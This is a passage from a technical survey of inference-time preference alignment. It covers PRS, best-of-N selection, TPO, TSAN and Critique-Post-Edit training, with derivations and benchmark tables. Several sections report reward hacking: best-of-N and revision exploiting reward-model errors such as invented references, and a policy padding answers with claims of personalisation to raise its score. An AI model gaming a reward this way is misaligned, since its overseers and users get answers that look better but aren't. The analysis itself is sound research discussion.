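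### Bringing in the reward

Ye and Ng's equation has no term for quality, so it would take the same form if the prompt told the model to make its draft worse. Good answers become more likely only if the model's critiques and revisions favour them. The equation also omits the reward model that PRS uses to choose a draft before criticising it. It gives the probability of one revision, whereas PRS samples many revisions from the same draft and critique.

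Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, start from the reward instead. They define an ideal distribution in which better answers are more probable:

p*(y | x) ∝ exp(κR(x, y))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and κ sets how strongly the distribution favours high scores. With κ = 1, an answer that scores 2 points more than another is 7.4 times as likely. As κ grows, nearly all the probability goes to the highest-scoring answer.

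Sampling from this distribution directly is impossible, so they sample from an easier one, called a proposal. The model writes a draft, a person writes feedback on it, and a second model revises it:

q(y | x) = Σ π(y₀ | x) × p(f | x, y₀) × π′(y | x, y₀, f)

This has the same structure as the equation for a user with a known preference, except that a person writes f and there is no z. The person's feedback should bring the proposal close to the ideal because it directly reflects what people want, which self-feedback does not. In PRS, the user's wishes enter through the stated preference, and the critique can only be as good as the model's interpretation of that preference.

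Importance sampling corrects for the difference between the two distributions by giving each sampled answer a weight of p*/q. If the proposal produces a wordy answer 80% of the time and a brief one 20% of the time, while the ideal is an even split, the wordy answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the brief one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The two answers then carry equal total weight on average.

Scheurer and colleagues could not calculate these weights, because q is another sum over every possible draft and critique. They assumed that q was the same for all the sampled revisions and let κ grow without limit, which leaves only the revision with the highest score. The first assumption has a cost. With finite κ and q treated as constant, the samples in the example would stay 80% wordy, so the habits of the reviser carry over into the result. The method then samples in effect from:

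q(y | x) × exp(κR(x, y)), rescaled to sum to 1

This has the form of Bayes' theorem, where a prior belief multiplied by the strength of the evidence gives an updated belief. The prior is what the draft-and-revise procedure tends to write, and the reward acts as evidence that an answer is good. The optimal policy in RLHF has the same form, with the original model as the prior and κ equal to 1/β. Scheurer and colleagues also derive their training method in Bayesian terms, with the feedback as the evidence that updates the model. On this view, a good critique improves the prior, so the reward model can select a good answer from fewer samples.

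How much is gained by choosing among several revisions depends on how they are scored. Scheurer and colleagues asked a language model whether each of five revised summaries incorporated the feedback, and kept the one with the highest probability of "yes". People preferred that summary to a randomly chosen revision 56% of the time. Choosing the longest revision did better, at 65%. Their 2022 method, choosing the revision most similar to the feedback, did no better than chance, at 48.3%. They suggest that it worked earlier because they had written the feedback themselves, while many annotators wrote it for the later study.

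### Sampling through comparisons

A different way to reach a target distribution is to move towards it one answer at a time. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which *PreSTO* (2026) describes in its work on faster sampling from language models, starts with a current answer y and proposes a new one, y′. It accepts the new answer with probability:

min{1, [p*(y′) × q(y | y′)] / [p*(y) × q(y′ | y)]}

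If the algorithm rejects y′, it keeps y and tries again. It needs only the ratio of the two target probabilities, so it doesn't have to add up the scores of all possible answers. In the long run, it visits each answer in proportion to its target probability.

A critique-and-revise loop fits the formula poorly as a source of proposals because the formula includes q(y | y′), the probability of going back from the new answer to the old one. A model asked to improve its answer will seldom return to the earlier version. If it moves from y to y′ with probability 0.2 and back with probability 0.01, the algorithm is certain to accept y′ only if the target makes it at least 20 times as probable as y. The algorithm would therefore reject many real improvements. Both probabilities are also sums over all possible critiques, so the software can't calculate them.

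With simpler proposals, comparing two answers can replace the calculation. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) uses Barker's older acceptance rule, which accepts y′ with probability p*(y′)/(p*(y) + p*(y′)). If p* is proportional to exp(R), this equals σ(R(y′) − R(y)), the Bradley–Terry probability that a person prefers y′ to y. Asking which answer is better and keeping that one is therefore a valid sampling step. The paper uses this method to study which outputs vision-language models treat as typical, by having them compare outputs generated with different settings.

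The same rule works for text if each proposal is a fresh draft from π(y | x, z). The software shows the user the current answer and a new draft, keeps whichever the user picks, and repeats. If the user's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the answers it keeps will eventually follow π(y | x, z) × exp(R(y)), rescaled. This is the target distribution of RLHF with β = 1, and the procedure reaches it without training or numerical scores. The procedure may need far more comparisons than any user would make, so in practice a judge would have to replace the user.

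The knockout step in PerFine also keeps the winner of each comparison, but its proposals are revisions, so this guarantee does not apply. The guarantee also fails if the judge always picks the higher-scoring answer. With a 2-point difference in reward, the Barker rule accepts the lower-scoring answer 12% of the time, which keeps the results varied. A judge that always picks the higher-scoring answer instead turns the process into a search for a single high-scoring answer. That may suit a user who needs only one reply, provided the judge's scores are right.

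These methods assume that a single score R can represent what someone prefers. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, drop this assumption. A group of users might prefer a concise answer to a funny one, a funny one to a detailed one, and a detailed one to a concise one. No set of scores can reproduce that circle. They work with U(y, y′), a measure of how strongly people prefer y′ to y, and define the probability of moving from one answer to the next as:

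P(y′ | y) ∝ π(y′) × exp(U(y, y′))

The new answer has to be plausible according to the original model and preferable to the current one. When U is a difference between two scores, the current answer cancels out, and a single step produces the RLHF optimum. Otherwise, the answers settle into a distribution that accounts for the circular preferences.

Koriyama and Liang prove that the distance from this final distribution shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The factor depends on the gap between U and the closest approximation that scores the two answers separately. If this gap is at most 0.1 everywhere, each step removes at least 90% of the remaining distance. They also show that, when the gap is small, the first step amounts to RLHF with each answer's average preference as its reward, the second adds the main effect of the circular part, and further steps change little.

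That agrees with experiments in which most of the improvement came in the first few rounds of revision, but the theorem does not explain their results. It applies only if the chance of revising y into y′ follows the formula for P, and a prompt that asks for an improved answer does not ensure this. A developer could come closer to the formula by drawing many new drafts and choosing one at random with weights exp(U(y, y′)), where U comes from a model of people's comparisons. This would replace the critique with a selection step, and the result would depend on how well that model predicts the user's choices.

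## Choosing among many drafts and revisions with a reward model

A reward model can compare many answers without involving the user. PRS uses one twice, first to pick the draft to revise and then to pick the final answer. The result depends on whether the user would also like the highest-scoring answers best.

### The search in PRS

With a budget of N answers, the standard version of PRS has five steps:

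1. Sample N₀ drafts from π(y₀ | x, z).
2. Score each draft with the reward model and keep the one with the highest score.
3. Sample one critique f of that draft.
4. Sample N₁ = N − N₀ revisions of the draft, using the critique, and score them.
5. Return the highest-scoring answer among all the drafts and revisions.

Because the drafts remain candidates alongside the revisions, poor revisions can't lower the reward model's score for the selected answer. They can still make the answer worse if the reward model overrates one of them.

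The search can also have more than two layers. In each new layer, the model writes a new critique of the best answer so far and samples more revisions. Ye and Ng call this tree-based generation, although only one answer per layer is revised. A draft that came second is never developed, even if its fault was easy to fix.

### Dividing the answers between drafts and revisions

Ye and Ng compared three ways of dividing the N answers between drafts and revisions. With (N, 0), all N are drafts, which is preference-conditioned sampling. With (0, N), the model writes a single draft and critique, then N revisions. The balanced setting, (N/2, N/2), produced much higher rewards than either.

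Diminishing returns probably explain much of this. If the scores of independent drafts follow a normal distribution, the best of 16 is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 32 is 2.07 above it, so the second 16 drafts add only 0.30. If the model instead writes 16 revisions of the best draft, and their scores have the same spread as the drafts' but an average 1 standard deviation higher, the best revision will be about 2.77 above the drafts' mean. The final score rises even though the typical revision scores lower than the draft it came from. The (0, N) setting doesn't get this benefit because it revises the first draft, whatever its score.

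The researchers also tried a greedy method based on Self-Refine, which revises the best answer so far and replaces it whenever the revision scores higher. It often did worse than PRS, which they attribute to poor exploration. With 128 answers from a Mistral model, PRS scores had a higher average and a wider spread than the scores of independent drafts. A wider spread helps because only the highest-scoring answer is used.

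The best revision did not consistently outscore the best draft. With Tulu-2-13B-DPO, it did so less than half the time. The rate was higher with two other models and generally rose with N. Ye and Ng also report that the best answer from both sets together scored higher than the best from either, but this is bound to happen because adding answers to a set can't lower its maximum. The comparison with an equal number of independent drafts is better evidence that revisions were worth sampling.

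More layers helped only when the budget of answers was large. With 64 or 128 answers from Llama-3-8B, going from one layer to about four raised the reward. With 16 answers, using more than two layers brought no benefit, probably because dividing them among four layers leaves only four in each. The differences were small, with all average rewards between about 0.17 and 0.18. The test used neither a preference nor a critique.

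### Best-of-32 results

Ye and Ng then tested the balanced setting on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks on which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. A reward model called ArmoRM chose one of 32 answers to each question. These are the win rates, adjusted on AlpacaEval for the length of the answers:

| Benchmark and model | One answer | Plain sampling, best of 32 | PRS, best of 32 |
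|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, Mistral-7B | 17.10 | 24.85 | 27.17 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B | 22.90 | 32.94 | 36.70 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Gemma-2-9B | 48.61 | 57.61 | 59.85 |
| Arena-Hard, Mistral Large | 70.4 | 79.1 | 80.3 |
| Arena-Hard, Llama-3.1-70B | 55.7 | 68.2 | 72.2 |
| Arena-Hard, Qwen2-72B | 46.9 | 63.9 | 65.4 |

In these runs, the model received the question and its own best draft, without a stated preference or critique, and wrote improved versions. The results therefore support using half of the samples for revisions, but they are not evidence that PRS can steer a model toward what a particular user wants.

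Most of the improvement came from sampling and selection. For Llama-3-8B, choosing among 32 independent answers added 10 points, and using half of that budget for revisions added 3.8 more. For five of the six models, PRS with 16 answers did better than plain sampling with 32, so revision saved some computation. But some of the gaps are small enough to be noise. Arena-Hard has only 500 questions, and Llama-3.1-70B's score with plain sampling fell from 69.5 to 68.2 when the number of answers rose from 16 to 32. Without the adjustment for length, Mistral-7B's AlpacaEval score was slightly lower with PRS (20.03) than with plain sampling (20.61).

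The comparison matches the number of answers but not the compute or time needed to produce them. For each revision, the model has to process the draft as well as the question, and revisions can't start until the reward model has scored all the drafts.

### Scorers that ignore the stated preference

In Ye and Ng's definition, PRS scores an answer with R(x, z, y), where z is the user's stated preference. They simplify this to R(x, y) when the preference matches what the reward model already scores highly, as it did in their main comparison of sampling methods. With any other preference, leaving out z can lead PRS to select answers that go against what the user asked for.

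Suppose a user asks for brevity and 10% of the model's drafts are long. If the reward model always scores long answers higher, the highest-scoring of 16 drafts will be long whenever at least one of them is long, which happens 81% of the time. With 32 drafts, this rises to 97%. Revision can make the problem worse, since any revision that adds material has a good chance of being selected.

The simplest remedy is to append z to the question given to the reward model. However, a reward model trained on comparisons without stated preferences may give z little weight. A developer can check this by scoring a short and a long answer with a request for brevity, then again with a request for detail, which should reverse the ranking. Ye and Ng cite Sun and colleagues (2024), who trained a reward model to score answers against written principles. A developer could also use a judge with the preference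 in its prompt, though this usually costs more per answer.

A program can check some preferences without using a model. It can count sentences or look for keywords, and discard every answer that fails before the reward model ranks the rest.

### Test-Time Preference Optimization

To get high rewards from a scorer that ignores z, a user of PRS has to work out what the scorer favours and put it into words. Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) have the model do this instead. Their method, *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (TPO), shows the model its best and worst answers and asks it to explain the difference.

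TPO starts by sampling five answers and scoring them with a reward model. It stores every answer and score in a cache, and takes the highest-scoring answer, y⁺, and the lowest-scoring one, y⁻. Each step then has three parts:

L ∼ π(· | p_loss, x, y⁺, y⁻)

G ∼ π(· | p_gradient, L)

y₁, …, y₅ ∼ π(· | p_update, G)

L is a "textual loss", which describes the strengths and weaknesses of the two answers and explains why one did better. G is a "textual gradient", a list of suggested changes to the better answer. The model uses G to write five new versions, which go into the cache with their scores. The next step uses the best and worst answers from the whole cache. After the last step, the software returns the best answer in the cache.

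The names are only an analogy to gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, in which a loss measures the error and a gradient gives the direction in which to change the weights. Here, nothing is differentiated and the weights stay the same. L and G are ordinary text, and together they form a critique made up of a diagnosis and a set of instructions.

One example question is how to get water in the desert. The worst answer suggests digging a hole or collecting dew, while the best describes five methods. The textual loss describes the best answer as comprehensive and detailed. The textual gradient contains suggestions to add case studies, the drawbacks of each method, practical tips and references. The revision adds examples, such as fog harvesting in the Atacama, and a paragraph recommending water-efficient appliances, but no references.

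A second example is about the BBC's 1957 April Fools' Day report on a Swiss spaghetti harvest. The textual gradient suggests adding a quotation to make the answer more engaging. The revision quotes a viewer asking about planting a sprig of spaghetti in tomato sauce, but this was the BBC's own joking advice to viewers who called in. The reward model scores only the text and cannot check who said the quoted words.

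#### Results after two steps

Li and colleagues tested two steps of TPO on three models. Llama-3.1-70B-SFT had learned from example answers but had no training on human preferences, while the other two models had already had such training. These are the scores before and after:

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard | Mathematics (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
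| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT | 27.8 → 33.0 | 16.8 → 40.5 | 44.1 → 69.7 | 61.8 → 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 36.9 → 39.1 | 34.9 → 48.5 | 59.0 → 69.5 | 66.4 → 71.6 |
| Mistral-Small-Instruct | 45.7 → 53.4 | 38.5 → 60.5 | 53.8 → 72.2 | 57.6 → 62.2 |

With TPO, the SFT model overtook the Instruct model without TPO on Arena-Hard and in mathematics. After adjustment for length, however, its gain on AlpacaEval shrinks from 23.7 points to 5.2, and it still trails the Instruct model. Much of the unadjusted gain therefore seems to come from longer answers. The mathematics results are harder to explain by length, since those answers are either right or wrong.

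Showing the model a bad answer helped. The researchers ran a version that critiqued only the best answer. On the SFT model, this version improved more slowly than TPO from the second step onwards, and it added little on the models with preference training. The first step produced the largest gain for all the models.

TPO depends on a model that can follow instructions well. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average reward fell from one step to the next.

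#### Comparison with best-of-N

Two steps of TPO produce 15 answers. GPT-4 preferred the result to the best of 30 independent answers in 65.2% of comparisons and to the best of 60 in 57.5%. The researchers present this as better results from fewer answers, but TPO also requires four critique calls, and its later prompts are longer.

They did not match the methods by computation, but their figures allow a rough comparison. They estimate that TPO uses 9.3 PFLOPs per question, where one PFLOP is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and allowed 4,096 tokens of context. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, 30 answers of 2,048 tokens from a 70-billion-parameter model take about 8.6 PFLOPs. The 65.2% win rate is therefore closer to a comparison at equal computation, but it isn't adjusted for length and may overstate TPO's advantage.

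Other results also suggest that adding steps is more efficient than sampling more answers per step. Four steps with five answers each reached about the same reward as two steps with 15 each, using 25 answers instead of 45 when the initial samples are included. But the steps have to run one after another, so the user may wait longer.

Li and colleagues also compare the compute TPO uses with the 72,840 PFLOPs needed to train a model on preferences, and conclude that TPO uses far less. This is true for a single question, but training happens once and TPO runs on every question, so after about 7,800 questions TPO has used more compute in total.

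TPO learns what the reward model favours, and the experiments did not include stated user preferences. Li and colleagues note that the prompts can include style constraints, so a developer could add the user's stated preference z to all three. The reward model would still need to take z into account. Otherwise, if a long answer scored higher than the short one the user had asked for, the textual loss would explain why the long answer was better.

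### Merging several good answers

TPO revises one answer at a time, although one draft may have the right tone and another the better facts. In *Textual Self-Attention Network* (TSAN), Mo, Ruan and colleagues (2026) have the model combine the strengths of several drafts. The model analyzes what each of the four highest-scoring answers does well and uses the analysis to write a merged answer. It then critiques the merged answer and samples four revisions of it. The reward model scores all the new answers, and the best four from all rounds so far go into the next round.

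TSAN is named after self-attention, the part of a language model that weighs information from different tokens. Self-attention compares a query with keys to decide how much of each value to use. In TSAN, the query is the user's question, and the numbered list of four answers serves as both the keys and the values. The "attention scores" are a written analysis rather than numbers, so no calculation guarantees that the strongest answer contributes the most.

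Two of the models show how mixed the results were. TPO and TSAN both ran for five rounds:

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard 2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-SFT | 3.01 | 4.91 | 5.5 | 22.0 |
| with TPO | 18.28 | 22.15 | 6.0 | 32.0 |
| with TSAN | 18.57 | 17.05 | 8.5 | 28.2 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 61.60 | 70.27 | 72.5 | 96.0 |
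| with TPO | 63.90 | 72.70 | 75.2 | 95.0 |
| with TSAN | 67.90 | 75.90 | 82.8 | 97.6 |

TSAN did better than TPO on all four measures with gpt-oss-20B, but on only two with the Llama model. Mo and colleagues compressed the Llama model's weights to about four bits each, and its starting scores were far below those in the TPO paper, so the two papers' figures aren't comparable. TSAN used 11.78 PFLOPs of computation per question, about 27% more than TPO.

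The method also improved the reward scores of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the small model on which TPO had failed. The researchers suggest that a weak model can compare concrete answers more easily than it can act on an abstract critique.

Merging can make answers too long. With Qwen-3-Plus, the unadjusted AlpacaEval score rose from 68.38 to 71.69, while the length-adjusted score fell from 65.08 to 57.56. Having to combine the strengths of four answers encourages the model to include something from each. The longer answer might suit a user who wants a thorough overview, but a user who asked for two sentences would probably do better with the best single draft.

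### How far selection can move the output

Best-of-N selection can only choose among answers the model has written. If an answer has probability π(y) on each draw, it appears at least once in N draws with probability at most N × π(y), so best-of-N can make any answer at most N times as likely. If the model writes a suitable answer once in 1,000 attempts, even a perfect selector with 32 drafts will return one at most 3.2% of the time.

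The usual measure of the overall change is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the log of the ratio between the new and old probabilities:

KL = Σ π_N(y) log [π_N(y) / π(y)]

Here π_N is the distribution of the answers that best-of-N returns. RLHF uses the same measure in its penalty for moving away from the original model. For best-of-N, researchers commonly use the formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

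To derive this formula, let the rank u of an answer be the share of the model's answers that score lower, a number between 0 and 1. If no two answers tie, the rank of a random draw is uniform. The best of N draws has a rank below u only if all N do, which has probability uᴺ, so the density of its rank is N × uᴺ⁻¹. Averaging the log of this density over the selected answers gives log N − (N − 1)/N.

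The value is 0.19 for two answers, 1.84 for 16, 2.50 for 32 and 3.86 for 128. It grows slowly because each doubling of the number of answers adds less than log 2, or 0.69. It doesn't depend on the reward model, so a useless one moves the output as far as a good one.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, and that the gap between them can be arbitrarily large. For example, if a model always writes the same answer, best-of-N changes nothing, so the true divergence is zero however large N is.

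These limits apply to selection from a fixed distribution. Adding z or a draft and critique to the prompt changes the distribution, so PRS and TPO can reach answers that the model would almost never write from the question alone. But log N − (N − 1)/N therefore doesn't limit how far their final answers move from the model's ordinary ones.

### Exploiting the reward model's errors

A high score may mean that an answer is good or that the reward model has overrated it. Write the score as R = q + e, where q is the answer's real quality and e is the error. Choosing the answer with the highest R favours both high q and high e. If q and e are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, half of the expected gain in score is error. On average, the highest-scoring of 32 answers would score 2.9 standard deviations of q above the mean, but its real quality would be only 1.5 above.

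In this simple case, drawing more answers still improves real quality. But it can reduce quality when a few bad answers get extremely high scores. Suppose one answer in 200 contains a flaw, such as an impressive list of invented references, that makes the reward model score it above all the others. The highest-scoring of 16 answers then has an 8% chance of containing the flaw, and the highest-scoring of 128 has a 47% chance. As N grows, real quality first rises and then falls, while the average reward keeps rising.

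This is another case of reward hacking. Mo and colleagues describe best-of-N as highly susceptible to it, giving wordy and formulaic answers as examples. Ye and Ng acknowledge that PRS may be susceptible too. Revision could add to the risk because it can steer answers toward flaws in the reward model that sampling would exploit only by chance. TPO, for example, asks the model to describe what seems to raise the reward model's scores, then to produce more of it.

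A rise in reward is therefore weak evidence of a better answer. If no scores tie, the best of N answers outscores one more random draw with probability N/(N + 1), or 97% for N = 32, even if the scores are random numbers. The reward comparisons between PRS and preference-conditioned sampling are more informative because both methods selected from the same number of answers, but they still measure quality with the scorer used for selection. A judge or reward model that wasn't used for selection provides a better test, as long as it doesn't share the same biases.

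### Dividing a fixed budget

Most experiments on dividing computation between new attempts and revisions use mathematics, science or code, where software can run a program on test cases or take a majority vote among final answers. Voting doesn't work for open-ended requests because every answer is worded differently, so the results apply only partly to following users' stated preferences.

Sharma and Chopra (2025) found a large advantage for revision in *The Sequential Edge*. They tested five open models, comparing independent attempts with successive ones that each built on those before, using the same total number of output tokens for both. The successive attempts did better in 43 of 45 comparisons. On a set of 30 competition problems, Qwen3-235B solved 76.7% with six successive attempts and 30.0% with six independent ones.

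The limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt may explain much of this. A hard competition problem can take more than that, and an independent attempt has to start over, while a successive one can continue from unfinished work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that splitting a budget among independent attempts helps only when each attempt has enough computation to make progress. Newer models generally gained less from the split because they could make better use of one long attempt.

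*DynScaling* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. Half of its answers are independent, as in the balanced setting of PRS. For each of the rest, the prompt includes several of the first answers, joined in random order. The method uses no reward model and chooses the final answer by majority vote. It also gives more of the budget to questions on which the answers disagree. It beat the other methods without a reward model on science and mathematics questions, and did worse when either the mixed sampling or the flexible budget was removed. PRS instead shows the reviser only the best draft, which keeps the prompt short but depends on accurate scoring.

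Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Replay Refinement*, counted all the computation, including the text the model reads. Their method revises a solution until a revision leaves it unchanged, then uses the remaining budget to start a new one. At equal computation, it tied with majority voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks and lost by up to 7.3 points on the other two. Nearly half of the first revisions changed nothing. At different budgets, starting new solutions added 3 to 6 points, while revising the original four added at most 2.5.

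The value of revision depended on how often it corrected wrong answers and how often it made correct ones wrong. Across models and benchmarks, the difference between these two rates correlated with the method's advantage over voting at 0.76. When revision made more answers wrong than it corrected, voting was ahead by 8.7 points on average. The extra attempts can also be wasted if there is no way to identify the good ones.

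Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measured both problems in five inexpensive reasoning models and counted every call toward the budget. In the two models that could run revision, a single round of critique and revision raised average accuracy by 0.8 points in mathematics and lowered it by 0.5 points in programming, compared with answering once. On tasks that required several actions in apps, reviewing progress every two steps lowered their average accuracy by 7.2 points.

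In another setting, each of the five models wrote three answers and then chose one itself. This raised average accuracy in mathematics by 4.0 points but lowered it in programming by 8.6. At least one of the three programs was correct in 457 of 500 cases, but the models submitted a correct one in only 376, often because the selection step returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised the number to 437. Ignoring the model's choice and submitting the program that passed the most example tests raised it to 453, at a lower cost.

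Stated preferences rarely come with example tests, so a system for user preferences is more likely to depend on a model to choose among drafts. If a later step fails, the system should at least return the best draft available. Generating extra answers may also waste money if a better model is available. In mathematics, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the most accurate of the inexpensive models, solved 86.7% of problems by choosing among three answers, at 17.6 cents per problem. Claude Opus 5.5 answered once and solved 95.0%, at 10.3 cents per problem. In programming, DeepSeek, answering once, was both cheaper and more accurate than Opus, although Opus matched its accuracy once Yang and colleagues supplied a missing software library.

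## Training the model on its own revisions

Writing many drafts and revisions for every question takes a lot of compute. When PRS is set to produce 16 answers, it generates 17 texts, counting the critique, to give the user one reply. A developer can instead run the procedure in advance on a large set of questions and train the model to write the winning answers directly. Constitutional AI used its revisions in this way. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) trains a Mistral model the same way, on each question and its revised answer, without the draft or critique. The trained model needs only one call per answer.

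### How PRS builds its training data

Ye and Ng first train Llama-2-13B on 21,934 examples from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. They then run three rounds, each with 10,000 new questions that have a preference attached. For each question, the current model runs the PRS search with eight drafts and eight revisions. They save the best of the 16 answers as a training example for that question and preference. If the best revision scored higher than the best draft, they also save it as an example of a successful revision, with the draft and critique in the prompt. They then retrain the model on everything saved so far plus the ShareGPT examples, and use the retrained model to generate the data for the next round.

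Retraining minimises a loss with three terms, each an average over one kind of example:

L = −E[log π(y | x)] − E[log π(y* | x, z)] − E[log π(y₁* | x, z, y₀*, f)]

Here y is a labelled answer from ShareGPT, y* is the best of the 16 answers, and y₁* is the best revision in cases where it beat the best draft, y₀*. The middle term saves calls by training the model to write in one step an answer that took 17 texts to find. The last term trains the model to revise, which should improve the data for the next round. No term trains it to write critiques, since the critique f appears only in a prompt.

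Three rounds require 30,000 × 17 = 510,000 texts. Replacing a full search with a single answer means generating 16 fewer texts each time, so it takes about 32,000 answers to offset the texts generated for the data, not counting the training itself.

### Results after three rounds

Ye and Ng tested the trained models on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4 as judge. Except in one row, the prompt included their common preference, which asks for detailed, in-depth answers. These are the win rates over three OpenAI models:

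| Training data | Against davinci-003 (805 questions) | Against ChatGPT (200) | Against GPT-4 (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT only | 79.61 | 51.26 | 22.11 |
| Plain sampling, no preference in the test prompt | 80.40 | 49.75 | 23.37 |
| Plain sampling, preference added at test time | 82.60 | 59.05 | 30.81 |
| Preference-conditioned sampling | 85.07 | 64.32 | 39.20 |
| PRS | 86.89 | 72.36 | 43.22 |

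Training raises the win rate against ChatGPT by 21 points in total. About 8 of these points come from training on plain samples, 5 from including preferences in training, and the other 8 from including revisions. But a win rate based on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3 points, and on the full set of 805 questions PRS led preference-conditioned sampling by only 1.8 points. Direct comparisons between these two trained models are better evidence. PRS won 58.2% of them on AlpacaEval. It won 53.5% and lost 25.7% on UltraChat, another set of questions, and won 40.4% and lost 30.3% on Evol-Instruct. So the revisions improved the training data, at least for users who want detail.

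Training on plain samples stopped helping after one round. These are the win rates over the starting model, with the common preference in every test prompt:

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 66.8 | 66.0 | 65.8 |
| Preference-conditioned sampling | 69.4 | 71.0 | 74.5 |
| PRS | 72 | 74 | 80 |

Ye and Ng think plain sampling produces poorer data, which weakens the model that generates the next batch. It may also matter that the plain samples contain no preferences, so training on them doesn't teach the model to use the preference in the test prompt.

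To test the revision term, a version of the model was trained without it, and the full search was run after each round. This version's answers received lower rewards than the complete method's, and its rewards fell in the third round. This suggests that a model trained only to answer gradually becomes worse at revising. But the test measured the best results of a search over 16 answers, so it doesn't show whether the term improves the single answer a user would see.

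For summaries, one round of training on 2,500 articles raised the average word-overlap score from 26.80 to 28.47 with preference-conditioned sampling and to 28.99 with PRS. Ye and Ng had no reward model for this task, so they selected summaries by their overlap with a human-written reference. The gain from revision is statistically significant but small, and this selection method requires reference summaries.

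### Five kinds of preference

The common preference describes what the reward model already likes. In a harder test, Ye and Ng appended one of five other kinds of preference to 100 AlpacaEval questions, varying the wording, and told GPT-4 which quality to judge. These are the win rates of the PRS-trained model:

| Preference | Against preference-conditioned sampling | Against plain sampling with the preference added at test time |
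|---|---|---|
| Humorous tone | 59.0 | 64.7 |
| Professional tone | 50.5 | 63.0 |
| Clarity | 50.5 | 60.0 |
| Thoroughness | 55.0 | 70.0 |
| Conciseness | 53.5 | 43.0 |

On conciseness, the PRS model lost 43 to 57 to the model trained on plain samples. With 100 questions this could be chance, but the model trained on preference-conditioned samples also lost to the plain-sample model, by 44 to 56. The PRS model did adjust its length to the request, averaging 199 tokens when asked for a concise answer and 508 when asked for a thorough one. The plain-sample model averaged 176 and 379, so PRS seems to have made answers longer whichever kind the user wanted.

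The reward model's bias toward detail is a more likely cause than too little practice with brevity, since nearly all the sample training preferences ask for concise answers. This bias may have led it to pick one of the longer answers even for a user who wanted a short one. The training algorithm includes the preference in the reward, but Ye and Ng don't report whether UltraRM-13B's scores took it into account. If the scores didn't, each round trained the model to treat slightly overlong answers as concise.

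They also tested the models on ToxiGen, a set of prompts that tend to elicit hateful text. The model trained on plain samples gave toxic answers 3.9% of the time. Adding a sentence to the prompt asking for a safe, considerate response cut this to 0.3%, and the models trained with preferences reached 0.2% with the same kind of request. Nearly all of the reduction came from stating the preference. None of the models were trained specifically for safety, so this is good evidence that stating a preference can improve a quality that the training didn't target.

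### Critique-Post-Edit

A reward model that returns only a number doesn't identify what was wrong with an answer, and training may raise the number without improving the answers. Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which a user asks about hotel restaurants near a robotics exhibition in Shanghai. The system has a profile of the user instead of a stated preference. The answer addresses the user by name, mentions the user's Tesla and compares a restaurant's atmosphere to the precision of servo motors. It ends with a note that it has fully considered the user's background and tastes. During training, notes like this raised the reward without making the advice more useful.

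Zhu and colleagues' remedy is a reward model that writes a critique before it gives scores. It reads the question, the profile and the answer, suggests improvements, and then rates helpfulness, personalisation and naturalness from −5 to 5. The reward is the average of the three scores, weighted 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25 respectively. They trained the model on about 22,000 examples with critiques and scores by GPT-4o mini.

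During training, the policy writes four answers to each question, receives a critique of each and revises them. The reward model scores the originals and the revisions. The training batch contains all the originals and a random half of the revisions. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF, then raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of those that scored worse, while limiting the size of each change.

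The revisions need different treatment, because the policy wrote them with a critique in its prompt and will have to answer without one. For a revised answer yₑ, the loss is:

−clip[π(yₑ) / πₑ(yₑ), 1 − ε₁, 1 + ε₂] × A

Here π(yₑ) is the probability that the current policy writes this answer unaided, πₑ(yₑ) is the answer's probability when the policy was revising, and A is how much better the answer scored than expected. The ratio is an importance weight, like the one Scheurer and colleagues used in their derivation. Clipping keeps it within a range around 1 so that a few revisions with extreme weights can't dominate the update.

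#### Results and ablations

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 300 questions from PersonaFeedback, a benchmark that pairs questions with user profiles, and on two other sets. GPT-4.1 was the judge, and its agreement with three human experts was about as high as theirs with one another. These are the win rates over GPT-4o, adjusted for length:

| Model | PersonaFeedback | AlpacaEval with profiles | PersonaMem |
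|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 31.0 | 20.2 |
| with PPO | 53.1 | 40.6 | 33.6 |
| with Critique-Post-Edit | 64.1 | 54.5 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 34.0 | 44.1 | 23.1 |
| with PPO | 65.2 | 53.8 | 44.6 |
| with Critique-Post-Edit | 76.8 | 64.0 | 67.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62.5 | 64.5 | 49.5 |

The paper's table gives 61.6 for the larger model with PPO, but its text gives 65.2, which matches the average of the six category scores in the table. The trained 14-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4.1 on two of the three tests. GPT-4.1 was also the judge, so any bias towards its own answers would have made it harder for the trained model to win.

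An experiment on the smaller model separated the effects of the new reward model and the revisions. Each version trained on six answers per question:

| Version | Win rate (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, no revisions | 51.78 | 995 |
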